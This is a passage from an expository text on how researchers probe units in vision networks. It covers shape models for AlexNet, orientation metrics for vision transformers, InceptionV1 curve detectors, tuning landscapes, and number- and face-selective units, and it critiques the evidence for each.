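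The equation is the *angular position and curvature* model, or APC model. It represents each shape as a list of points along its outline. Each point has an angular position a, measured around the centre of the shape, and a curvature c, which runs from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp corner. The predicted response to shape i is

R(i) = k · max over j of [ exp(−(c(i,j) − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a(i,j) − μa)² / 2σa²) ]

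where j runs over the points of the outline. The unit prefers curvature μc at position μa, and σc and σa set how far a point can depart from these values before the response drops. Suppose a unit prefers sharp corners at the upper left, with μc = 1, σc = 0.4, μa = 135° and σa = 23°. A corner of curvature 1 at 135 degrees gives the full response k. A gentler corner of curvature 0.6 at the same place gives 0.61k, and the gentler corner at 158 degrees gives 0.37k. Because of the maximum, only the best point counts, and the rest of the outline has no effect.

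To fit the model, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four parameters, or 65,536 combinations. For each unit they kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the 362 measured responses, then set the scale k by least squares. For unit 113 of the second convolutional layer, for instance, the best fit was a preference for a sharp corner at the upper left, with a correlation just under 0.8. Such a corner appears in all eight shapes that produced the unit's strongest responses and in none of the eight that produced its weakest.

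Pospisil and colleagues reported the quality of fit as a distribution for each layer instead of counting units above a cut-off. The fits were poor in the first layer because the shapes were larger than its 11-pixel fields. From the second layer to the last, the fits improved modestly with depth. The median correlation in these layers was somewhat higher than the 0.48 found for 109 V4 neurons, but that comparison favours the network because its responses contain no noise. After the researchers corrected for noise in the recordings, the median for V4 was higher than for any layer of AlexNet.

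Two controls tested whether the search was so flexible that it would fit anything. Shuffling each unit's responses among the 362 shapes brought 99 percent of the correlations below 0.07, whereas 99 percent of the original correlations were above that value. In an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, 14 percent of units had a correlation above 0.5, but none reached the top of the range found in the trained network. A moderate fit can therefore arise without learning, and only the best fits are evidence of something that training produced.

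A good fit at the centre of the field isn't enough either. If a unit responds to a corner at the upper left of an object, it should keep the same preferences when the object moves a little. Pospisil and colleagues shifted the shapes sideways in two-pixel steps and computed

TI = Σ Cov(p(i), p(j)) / Σ SD(p(i)) SD(p(j))

where p(i) is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. If moving the shapes halves every response but keeps their proportions, TI (for translation invariance) is still 1. If preferences at different positions are unrelated, it is 0.

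Unit 113 did poorly on this test. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left of centre, its overall response was still 87 percent of the maximum, but its preferences had almost no correlation with those at the centre. Translation invariance (TI) rose strongly with depth, and only the four deepest layers had medians close to or above that of the 39 V4 neurons tested in the same way. The best unit on both criteria, unit 3591 in the second-last layer, had a correlation of about 0.77 and a TI of about 0.9.

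The reviewers for the journal *eLife* doubted that these results showed anything new. They argued that both the brain and the network had learned from natural scenes, in which outlines matter, and that a convolutional network is designed to ignore position. Pospisil and colleagues replied to the first objection that the monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had never seen most of ImageNet's categories, so nobody could have predicted a match between single units and single neurons. They answered the second with the untrained network, which has the same architecture but whose units in the last three layers very rarely reached the median TI of the trained ones. Convolution guarantees that shifting the image shifts the whole map of activations, but not that the unit at one fixed place on the map keeps its preferences. They also conceded that only a minority of units match V4 once all their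 criteria apply, including how the units respond to photographs.

Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units in each layer that came closest to the ideal on both fit and invariance, then found which of 50,000 photographs produced the strongest responses in each. The apparent corner detector in the second layer responded to lines at a particular orientation. It had responded to shapes with a long contour ending in a point at the upper left because such contours contain that line. Another of the ten units in that layer responded as readily to the texture of a bedspread as to the edges of objects. In the third to fifth convolutional layers, the photographs more often agreed with the fitted model. One unit responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the output layer, the ten best units were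 those for five animals with pointed ears or horns and five kinds of rounded object, including golf balls and bathing caps.

The photographs also excited these units more than the shapes did. The best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the output layer. Part of this gap arises because the best photograph was chosen from 50,000 images and the best shape from only 362. When Pospisil and colleagues compared the shapes with 362 random photographs across all units, the two sets produced similar ranges of response in the convolutional layers. From the sixth layer on, the range for shapes was still only a third to a half of that for photographs. The outline of an object is therefore at most one of several things that drive the late units, and the shape set cannot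 reveal the others. The shapes did reveal preferences that fit the unit's category, which supports Rust and Movshon's case for using drawn stimuli to generate hypotheses.

### Gratings for vision transformers

*IRIS*, published in August 2026, applies the grating protocol to vision transformers, whose units lack the definite location and filter of units in AlexNet. It measures responses at nine depths in each model and averages them over all the patches of the image. It treats as units the raw coordinates of a patch's representation, the neurons in the small fully connected networks inside each transformer block, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large set. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and learned from 256 photographs, each rotated by a random angle so that the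 usual excess of horizontal and vertical edges would not bias the features.

Three of the four *IRIS* metrics describe single units. The first is the vector sum given above, computed after subtracting the minimum. The second, the orientation recruitment score, is the fraction of units whose vector sum is too high to attribute to chance. The method shuffles the orientation labels of a unit's curve many times, recomputes the vector sum at all five spatial frequencies and keeps the highest value each time, since the real value is also the highest of five. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a vector sum at least as high as the real one. The test detects orderly curves even when they are weakly modulated, so a response that varies smoothly by 1 percent can pass. A unit with two equal peaks 90 degrees apart will fail.

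The third metric is the width of the tuning curve. For each selective unit, *IRIS* fits the curve

r(θ) = b + A exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θpref) − 1])

which is a bell shape wrapped around a circle, with floor b, height A and sharpness κ. The half-width at half the height is ½ arccos(1 − ln 2/κ), so a κ of 2 corresponds to about 25 degrees.

The fourth metric, the representational similarity score, uses the whole population of units. For each of the roughly 259,000 pairs of gratings, it measures how much the model's activations differ and how far apart the orientations are. The score is the correlation between these two measures across all pairs. It is high if gratings with similar orientations produce similar activations, whatever their phase and frequency. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the score, so computing it doesn't require deciding what counts as a unit.

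In most of the models, the similarity score rises over the early layers and then falls at a depth that depends on how the model was trained. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn by matching their own outputs for different views of an image, the score stays high until about 60 percent of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns to predict the next part of its input, it drops sharply after the first tenth of the network. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it is still rising at the last layer. The recruitment score is also higher in early layers, and tuning widths are mostly between 15 and 40 degrees, which is typical of neurons in the primary visual cortex.

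*IRIS* concludes that the training method matters more than the data or the architecture. The evidence for this is weaker than the statement suggests, because it tests one large model per method, and those models also differ in their training data. A separate comparison varies the data while holding the method fixed, but only for models trained to match images with captions. The evidence on size is stronger, because small and large models in four of the five families tested have nearly the same curve when depth is expressed as a fraction of the total. The exception is AIMv2, whose larger versions have the same number of layers but wider ones.

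Checkpoints saved during the training of one large model show that some of its neurons are selective for orientation even with random weights. Training increases the number of these neurons in the early and middle layers and reduces it in the deep layers. The early layers stabilize first.

A more practical claim is that the layer where the similarity score peaks is also the best layer from which to start fine-tuning for new tasks. *IRIS* reports that the two layers matched closely in all six models tested, and that the score tracked performance better than eight alternatives did. MAE, one of the six, does not fit this claim easily, because its score was still rising at the last layer, yet performance reportedly falls sharply when fine-tuning starts in the last few blocks.

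A layer can still carry orientation after its similarity score falls. *IRIS* trained a simple linear readout on some of the gratings and tested it on the rest. The readout recovered orientation with a score above 95 percent in every layer of every model, including layers where the similarity score had already dropped. If a layer's activations vary mainly with spatial frequency, two gratings with the same orientation but different frequencies lie far apart, which lowers the similarity score. A linear readout can still recover orientation by using only the directions that carry it. The training gratings included every orientation in the test set, though at other phases and frequencies, so the test doesn't show that the readout would work for new angles.

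All 720 gratings are made of straight stripes, so a unit that responds more strongly to an arc than to any straight line may respond weakly to all of them. Finding such a unit requires curved stimuli.

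## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains a family of ten curve units, each of which responds most strongly to arcs at a different orientation. For one of them, 3b:379, the sum before the ReLU averages about −200. Cammarata and colleagues used drawn arcs to test units for a preference for curves. They expected to need a week to understand the family but spent months on it. Their 2020 study describes what the units respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, January 2021) explains how the network's weights produce those responses.

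Both articles belong to a series in the online journal Distill on the units of InceptionV1 and their connections. Distill describes the series as early-stage exploratory research. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the series, reports that researchers disagreed about whether network units respond to properties a person could name. Some took such units almost for granted. Others thought the apparent examples were mistakes, or that networks rely mainly on texture and on patterns people cannot perceive.

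Curves made a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, and nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate the 3b units from the pixels. The training labels were for objects, so nothing in the training rewarded the network for detecting curves.

### Four claims

When a 3b curve unit responds strongly, the image almost always contains a curve. This is fairly easy to show, but Cammarata and colleagues wanted to establish more, so they divided the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims.

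| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The units respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to occur with curves | Images optimised to excite a unit; attribution to the previous layer |
| Generality | They respond to curves of many radii, whatever the colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | They have no meaningful second function | Photographs labelled by hand at every level of activation |
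| Family | Together they cover all orientations | Rotated photographs; drawn curves |

The claim that curve detectors respond only to curves is the hardest to prove, because they might respond to something else only rarely. Some units in the same network clearly respond to several unrelated kinds of stimulus. Olah and colleagues call these units *polysemantic* and describe one, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

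### Images optimised to excite a unit

The evidence for causality starts with *feature visualization*, a method for creating an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The experimenter starts from an arbitrary image, such as random noise, and computes the same gradient that Luo and colleagues used to map receptive fields. The experimenter then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps many times, each time using the new image.

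This always produced curves for the 3b units. Cammarata and colleagues also generated several images at once, adding a diversity term that rewards the images for differing from one another. The curve units still produced only curves, whereas a unit like 4e:55 would probably produce some images with parts of cats and others with parts of cars.

Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because the procedure adds things to the image only to make the unit respond more. The same reasoning applies to everything else in the image. The two sides of the curve had strongly contrasting colours, and short lines ran at right angles to it like the teeth of a comb, so the units respond to something slightly more specific than a bare arc.

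Cammarata and colleagues call the response to perpendicular lines *combing*, and they also found it in networks trained on photographs of places. They mention that other researchers optimised images for a neuron in area V4 of a macaque and obtained a circular shape with lines pointing outwards. They offer several explanations without choosing one. One is that many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The response might also help the network detect fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors from earlier units.

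Feature visualization optimises an image to show what excites a unit most. If a unit responded strongly to curves and weakly to a completely different kind of picture, the image would show only the curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also examined photographs from across the full range of activation levels.

### Unit 3b:379 on photographs

This part of the study focuses on one unit, 3b:379, because the analysis required a lot of manual work. The unit responds in 11 percent of cases, and strong responses are very rare even among these, because the frequency of its activations falls exponentially as their strength increases. The photographs that produced the strongest responses contained curves much like those in the optimised images. Weaker responses came from curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or flawed in some other way.

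Many of the photographs that activated the unit most were of clocks, so it could have been detecting clocks rather than curves. To find out, Cammarata and colleagues split the unit's sum before the ReLU into contributions from each unit at each position in the previous layer, 3a. Each contribution is an activation times its weight.

This way of dividing up a response is called *attribution*. A list of these contributions is hard to interpret, so the researchers used feature visualization to create an image that excites the same 3a units in the same proportions. They used the contributions' absolute values so that the image would also show what had lowered the sum. The images traced curves in the photographs, which indicates that a clock excites 3b:379 because of its curves.

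Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation. He placed each image in one of four groups:

- *Curve*: the image has a curve at about the preferred orientation, extending across most of its width.
- *Imperfect curve*: a similar curve has at least one clear defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it.
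- *Unrelated*: the image has no curve.
- *Opposing curve*: the curve is more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, but many photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves also activated the unit. Attribution images for many of these photographs showed faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of arcs. The study suggests that the unit is a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

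That conclusion needs better evidence. The attribution images depend on the unit's own weights and on 3a units that include many line and curve detectors, so they are likely to show curved marks wherever 3b:379 responded, even if a person would see no curve in the photograph. A second labeller who had not seen the attribution images could have provided an independent check.

### Why 55 percent, and why no precision-recall curve

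Sampling each band of activation equally makes strong responses look much more common than they are. When Cammarata and colleagues corrected for this, strong responses became too rare to see on the plot. Most of the images labelled as curves now appeared to excite the unit weakly or not at all.

Cammarata and colleagues argue that the frequency of an activation level is the wrong measure of its importance, because weak activations have little effect on later layers. They instead multiplied each level by its probability, which gives its contribution to the unit's average activation, or expected value. Under an exponential distribution, for example, the weaker half of the positive activations supplies only 15 percent of the average, while the strongest tenth supplies 33 percent. They consider this weighting conservative because max-pooling layers favour strong activations even more, passing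 on only the highest value in each neighbourhood.

With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the expected activation of 3b:379. The other 45 percent comes from photographs that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The study attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that happen to excite the unit. If the labels are mostly right, however, almost half of the unit's average activation comes from images in which a person saw no matching curve, and the claim of purity depends heavily on the attribution images.

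A more familiar way to evaluate a detector is a precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of the detector's positive responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it detects. Cammarata and colleagues did not give a precision-recall curve because labelling errors would have dominated the recall. Suppose that a million image patches include 1,000 with clear curves, and that a unit responds strongly to exactly those. If the labeller mistakes one in every hundred of the other patches for a curve, the labels will include 9,990 false curves. The unit's recall will appear to be 1,000 out of 10,990, or 9 percent, even though it made no errors.

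### Rotating photographs

To test whether the ten units respond to rotated versions of the same feature, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one unit and recorded the activations of all ten. Plotting these activations against the angle of rotation gives a *joint tuning curve*. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation. As the photograph turned away from that orientation, the unit's activation fell and its neighbour's rose.

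This is stronger evidence than ten separate tuning curves would be. If each unit responded to its own kind of object, such as bowls for upward-facing curves and arches for downward-facing ones, a photograph chosen because it excited one unit would probably not excite the others when rotated.

Rotation changes only the orientation, however. To vary the curvature as well, Cammarata and colleagues had to draw their own stimuli.

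### Drawn curves and the triangular map

A program drew curves of any chosen orientation and curvature, and each unit's activations were plotted as a heatmap with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other. The strongest responses came from curves whose orientation and curvature resembled those in the unit's optimised images. Some reached 24 standard deviations above the unit's average across the dataset. Activations are not normally distributed, so this figure cannot be converted into a probability in the usual way. The average also covers all photographs, most of which contain no suitable curve, so the figure does not show how the drawn curves compare with the photographs that activate the unit most.

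The region of strong response was roughly triangular. For nearly straight curves, the unit responded only within a narrow range of orientations, and the range widened as the curves became tighter. Cammarata and colleagues explain this by the range of directions within each curve, since a full circle includes arcs facing every direction and a straight line includes no arcs.

The width of a curve unit's tuning curve depends on the curvature of the test stimulus as well as on the unit. An arc 60 pixels long covers about 29 degrees of its circle if the radius is 120 pixels, 57 degrees if the radius is 60 pixels (close to what Olah and colleagues report for the 3b units), and 115 degrees if the radius is 30 pixels. If a unit prefers curves that bulge towards 30 degrees, the tightest of these arcs still includes a short piece facing that way after the experimenter has turned it 50 degrees away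 from that direction, while the flattest no longer does after a turn of 15 degrees.

### Small changes with large effects

The triangle contained thin streaks, which Cammarata and colleagues call wisps, where a barely noticeable change in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the units are fragile and found the same problem in other families of units, including edge detectors in the network's second layer.

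They had varied only two properties of a simple drawing, so they expected arbitrary changes to the pixels to include even worse cases. The wisps also limit what a single reading can show. If an experimenter draws one arc every ten degrees, some arcs may fall on a wisp and others just beside it, which could add peaks or dips to the tuning curve.

This finding qualifies the claim that the units detect curves in general. They respond to a wide variety of curves, but how strongly they respond to a particular one can depend on details not obviously related to its being a curve.

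### From angles to curves

The units also respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. They might therefore respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, and to curves only because curves contain such edges. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner.

On the heatmap for angles, the strong responses formed two lines instead of a filled triangle. Each line appeared where one side of the angle lay along the tangent of the unit's preferred curve. For example, if the two sides point 20 degrees to the left and right of the angle's overall direction, turning the whole figure 20 degrees one way aligns the first side, and turning it 20 degrees the other way aligns the second. The response was strongest where the two lines met, which is where the angle most resembled a curve at the preferred orientation.

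The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, going from sharp angles to smooth arcs. The strongest response rose at every step, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. The space filled in because a rounded shape also contains the directions between those of the two sides. The rising peak is more important, because a unit that needed only one edge in the right direction should not respond more strongly as the corner becomes rounder.

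Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that angles are only one alternative among many, because nobody can draw every possible shape. They also filled in the shapes and added colour, and report that these changes made little difference. This is compatible with the contrasting colours in the optimised images if the units respond more strongly to some contrast across the curve, largely regardless of which colours provide it.

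### Radial tuning curves and echoes

InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers: conv2d2 (the third convolutional layer), 3a, 3b and 4a. Heatmaps comparing them all would take up a lot of space, so Cammarata and colleagues introduced the *radial tuning curve*, in which the angle represents the stimulus's orientation and the distance from the centre represents a unit's activation. Each unit appears as a lobe pointing towards its preferred orientation, and a whole family of units fits in one plot.

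Conv2d2 has two kinds of curve units. Some respond most strongly to several small curves nested inside one another, which may help later units respond to a wide range of radii. Others respond to a line with several shorter lines projecting from it. The radial plot for this layer shows a second, weaker lobe 180 degrees from the main one, which Cammarata and colleagues call an *echo*. The 3a units also have echoes but otherwise resemble the 3b units, which have none.

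The size of the receptive fields may explain part of this pattern. A conv2d2 unit's receptive field can be at most 19 pixels wide, because the filters and strides that widen it are the same as in the worked example based on Zeiler and Fergus's network. Across 19 pixels, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels bends by less than one pixel, which is too little to distinguish it clearly from the same arc rotated by 180 degrees. In 3b, the limit for units with 5×5 filters is 91 pixels, and the same arc bends by about 21. In 3a, the limit is 59 pixels and the arc bends by nearly 8, which should be enough to distinguish the two directions if the unit uses most of its field, so the echoes in 3a probably have another cause as well. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later interpreted curve units whose tuning repeats after 180 degrees as responding to a second component of a shared code for orientation.

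### Gaps, double curves and coffee cups

The radial plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten units responds strongly. Unit 3b:379 seems to respond up to about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If all ten units did the same and were evenly spaced, there would be no gaps. The gaps therefore seem to result from uneven spacing rather than too few units.

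Cammarata and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two orientations and help cover the missing angles. This weakens the claim that the family covers all orientations, because coverage depends partly on units outside the ten. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of units that respond to curves in several of the gaps.

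Cammarata and colleagues concluded that unit 4a:406, in layer 4a, is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions than as a detector of upward-facing curves. Its responses to drawn curves had suggested the latter, but it also responded to curves at two other angles, which that description did not explain. Photographs that excited the unit showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Other curve units in 4a also seem to respond to particular kinds of object.

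Further tests showed that 3b:379 responds to a simpler shape than the clock the photographs had suggested. For 4a:406, the drawings suggested a simple shape, but the photographs showed that this description needed correcting. Pospisil and colleagues similarly found from photographs that an apparent corner detector in AlexNet responds to lines. Cammarata and colleagues admit that the choice of description for 4a:406 is partly subjective, since the network has no sharp boundary between units for abstract shapes and units for things in the world.

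It is unclear how far these results extend to other networks. Olah and colleagues show curve units from AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, and report finding them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, but they describe their evidence for shared features across models as anecdotal. The researchers also found the families by inspection. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) cites curve orientation as an example of a property that Cammarata and colleagues had to identify manually.

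### Setting the weights by hand

All of these tests stimulate the unit and record its response. *Curve Circuits* instead examines the weights to find out how the network computes that response and whether a person who understands the method can reproduce it.

Olah and colleagues had already described the main step, from the 3a curve units to the 3b curve units. A block of 5×5 weights connects each 3a curve unit to each 3b curve unit, with one weight for each relative position. When the two units prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights form the shape of the 3b unit's preferred curve. The 3b unit's weighted sum therefore rises when short pieces of arc appear in the right places along a longer arc. When the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of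 the curve that better matches the 3a unit. The pattern rotates with the 3b unit's preferred orientation, so someone who understands the weights for one unit largely understands those for the other nine.

The negative weights also suggest how 3b could lose the echoes of 3a. Suppose one 3a unit has an activation of 1 for an arc at 30 degrees and an echo of 0.3 for an arc at 210 degrees, and another unit has the reverse. If a 3b unit adds the first activation and subtracts half of the second, its sum is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for the arc at 30 degrees and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the arc at 210 degrees. The ReLU turns the negative sum into zero.

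This description of the weights is slightly simplified. Before applying the 5×5 filters of 3b, the network combines the 3a channels into a smaller number and applies a ReLU. Olah and colleagues ignore that ReLU and multiply the two sets of weights together into a single block.

To test their understanding, the researchers built a set of curve detectors by setting every weight by hand instead of training a network. The hand-built circuit has roughly the same structure as the learned one. Edge detectors feed into line detectors and simple curve detectors, which feed into the final curve units, and each family contains rotated copies of one design. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers.

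Cammarata and colleagues then tested the hand-built and learned units on the same drawn curves and compared their activations. They report that the hand-built units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The method they had read from the weights is therefore enough to produce the main features of the measured tuning. However, the hand-built units lack the learned ones' tolerance for different colours and textures.

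A harder test is to replace the learned units in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones and measure how well the network classifies photographs. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems about network internals, reports that the researchers did this for a circuit of about 50,000 weights and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. The strength of that result depends on how much performance falls when the curve units are removed. They make up only ten of the 480 channels in 3b, so the network might classify most photographs correctly without them.

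Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights leading into the learned curve units, and say they do not understand what these weights do. The hand-built network has no such weights. A comparison that uses only drawn curves cannot reveal whether some of them occasionally make a learned unit respond to something other than a curve.

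## When a measured tuning curve misleads

An experimenter can place a stimulus correctly, measure a clean tuning curve and still draw a false conclusion from it. The unit may respond just as strongly to pictures outside the test set. Another property that changes along with the tested one may be causing the response. The same tuning may appear in a network that has learned nothing. The unit may behave differently on ordinary photographs. The network may work just as well without the unit.

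### Peaks outside the tested images

A tuning curve follows one path through the space of possible images and cannot show peaks elsewhere. For example, the polysemantic unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. If an experimenter who knows only about the cats rotates a picture of a cat's face and plots the activation, the plot might well show one smooth peak. The measurement would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the unit detects only cat faces, since the test images included no cars and could not reveal the unit's response to them.

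Wang and Ponce looked for such peaks systematically in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022). They treated a unit's activation as the height of a landscape over the space of images. A *level set* is the set of all images that give the unit the same activation, like a contour line joining points of equal height on a map. Around a single hill, the contour lines are closed loops. If there are two hills, the lines near the summits form a separate loop around each. Tracking how the lines change with height therefore shows how many peaks there are.

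Pixel images can vary in far too many ways to draw such lines directly. Wang and Ponce used an image generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a naturalistic picture. A search algorithm adjusted the numbers until the picture excited a chosen unit as strongly as possible. They then took the three main directions in which the numbers had changed during the search and laid a hemisphere through the peak in the space those directions define. They showed the unit a regular grid of pictures from the hemisphere, interpolated between its responses to get a smooth map, and drew 21 contour lines on the map.

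They made 90 such maps for recording sites in the visual cortex of monkeys, and repeated the procedure on 38,012 units from ten layers of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its images. On each map they found the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. In later cortical areas and deeper layers, the contour tended to remain a single loop at lower levels. Early areas more often had irregular maps with several peaks. Going by these maps alone, a typical deep unit has one clean peak.

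A second experiment on the network contradicts this. Here Wang and Ponce could search the generator's whole range of images instead of one hemisphere. Each search looked for a list of numbers z that minimises

|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I*)

where G(z) is the generated picture, f its activation, c the chosen level, I* the picture at the unit's peak and D a measure of how different two pictures look. The first term pulls the search onto the level set. If β is positive, the search ends at a picture on the level set that resembles the peak picture, and if β is negative, at one that differs from it as much as possible. Some searches started from the peak and should have stayed on the same hill. Others started from random pictures and could end on any hill. In all, Wang and Ponce ran 792,000 searches on 360 units in six layers.

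In every layer, the searches that started from random pictures ended further from the peak. In two middle layers, they ended about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far away as searches starting from the peak could reach, and the ratio was larger in the deepest layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that units generally have several separate peaks, and that the peaks of deep units are the most isolated.

Near a single peak, deep units are simple. In the penultimate layer, the most different picture at a given level was on average only 1.8 times as far from the peak picture as the most similar one. The activation therefore falls at roughly the same rate whichever way the picture changes. A function that depends only on the distance from a centre is a *radial basis function*, for example

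f(x) = A exp(−d(x, x₀)² / 2σ²)

where d(x, x₀) is the distance between picture x and the preferred picture x₀. One such function describes a deep unit well near its peak but misses its other peaks. Middle-layer units have steep directions and almost flat ones even near the peak, so their tuning curves depend more on which property the experimenter varies.

Wang and Ponce's evidence for separate hills depends on the assumption that a search can reach every part of a connected level set. If some searches got stuck partway along a ridge, one long hill would look like two. The study also covers only one network and only the pictures that one generator can produce.

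Most of the loops on the monkey maps did not correspond to any change a person could name. One exception was a loop whose pictures showed the same round object in every hue of the colour circle, so that neuron's response depended little on the object's colour. If nameable changes are rare, tuning curves over nameable properties cover only a small part of what affects a unit.

The remedy is to search a wide range of images for other peaks, as the hand-labelled photographs for 3b:379 and the diversity term in feature visualization help to do. These methods can find a second peak but cannot prove that there is none.

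### Number or edge length

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, whatever the items are. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of all 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer.

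Adding dots also changes other properties of a picture. Thirty dots of a fixed size, for example, cover thirty times the area of one. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of pictures. In the first, the dots had about the same radius, 7 pixels. In the second, their total area stayed at 1,200 pixels and their spacing was roughly constant. In the third, the items had various shapes and, for numbers above four, filled the same overall outline. Each set had seven pictures for each number, making 336 pictures in all.

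An analysis of variance tests whether average responses differ by more than chance would explain. A unit counted as number-selective if this test found, at a threshold of p = 0.01, an effect of number but no effect of picture set, either alone or in combination with number. By this standard, 3,601 units, or 9.6 percent, were number-selective. Their averaged tuning curves had a single peak and fell more slowly towards larger numbers than towards smaller ones, as the monkey neurons' curves do. On a logarithmic axis, the curves were nearly symmetric and about equally wide.

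Just over a third of these units responded most strongly to 1 or 30, the ends of the tested range, so their true peaks may lie outside it. Nasr and Nieder later found units tuned to zero (*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition*, 2021).

Even three sets of pictures don't rule out every other explanation. A unit might instead respond to the total length of the dots' edges. Eight dots have about 352 pixels of edge if each has a radius of 7 pixels, and about 347 if their total area is 1,200 pixels. A unit that responds most to about 350 pixels of edge would therefore peak at eight dots in both sets and look like a detector of the number eight. Its two curves would separate only further from the peak, since sixteen dots have 704 pixels of edge in the first set and 491 in the second.

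Researchers have had the same worry about the human brain. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations in early visual cortex* describes the view that apparent number tuning reflects density or fine-scale contrast, but finds that the evidence increasingly favours tuning to number itself.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that 336 images are too few for so many units. When they repeated the test with more images, about 2 percent of the units passed with 20 images per combination of number and set, and none passed with 80. They conclude that the units had appeared number-selective only because the sample was small, and that the network has no number sense.

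Their result may point to a different problem. The test treats each unit separately, so having more units only increases the number that pass by luck. If no response depended on the pictures' content and the test's assumptions held, about 1 percent of the units would pass, whether there were 7 pictures or 80. The share would not start at 9.6 percent or fall to zero.

The second half of the criterion explains the pattern better. A unit passes only if the test detects no effect of picture set, and a small sample misses small effects. A unit that responds partly to dot size or edge length can therefore pass as a pure number unit with 7 pictures per combination, but with 80 the test detects that dependence and the unit fails. On this reading, almost every unit that varies with number also varies at least slightly with the dots' appearance. That counts against an abstract code for number, but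 a significance test cannot show whether the dependence is large enough to matter. Reporting how much of each unit's variation comes from number and how much from the picture set would show this.

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots. In this network, 68.4 percent of the units passed the test, and about 60 percent still passed with 100 pictures per combination, so the test can find number-selective units when a network has them. But the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when dot sizes varied 50 percent more than in training, though it stayed high for up to four dots. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (Kajić and Nematzadeh, 2023) found a similar weakness across several families of networks. Even the best ones could not tell larger from smaller quantities when the test pictures differed from the training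 pictures.

### Tuned units in untrained networks

Nasr and colleagues proposed that number selectivity arises as a by-product of exposure to natural images. Zhang and Wu applied the original test to the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 percent of the units passed, more than in the trained network. Zhang and Wu took this as further proof that the test was faulty. Kim and colleagues also reported number-selective units in untrained networks in 2021, but concluded that a number sense can arise without learning. Both interpretations undermine the claim that training on natural images produced the units.

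Random weights can produce a peak quite easily. Suppose one unit's activation falls with the number of dots n, as max(0, 10 − n), and another's rises, as max(0, n − 10). A unit in the next layer with a bias of 5 and a weight of −1 on each has the activation

max(0, 5 − max(0, 10 − n) − max(0, n − 10))

which peaks at ten dots and is zero at five or fewer and fifteen or more. Among tens of thousands of random combinations, some will resemble this one.

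The effect also occurs with faces. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, showed grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object to 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. The significance threshold was p = 0.001 with no correction for the number of tests, so some units would pass by chance. But as a group, the units also responded more to faces in new sets of photographs and less to faces with scrambled parts, which units selected by chance would not do.

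Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred categories other than faces. In the sample they studied in detail, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. When they tested untrained networks on the thousand ImageNet categories, they found selective units for 39 of the categories. Categories whose pictures formed a tight cluster in the untrained network's activations tended to have more selective units.

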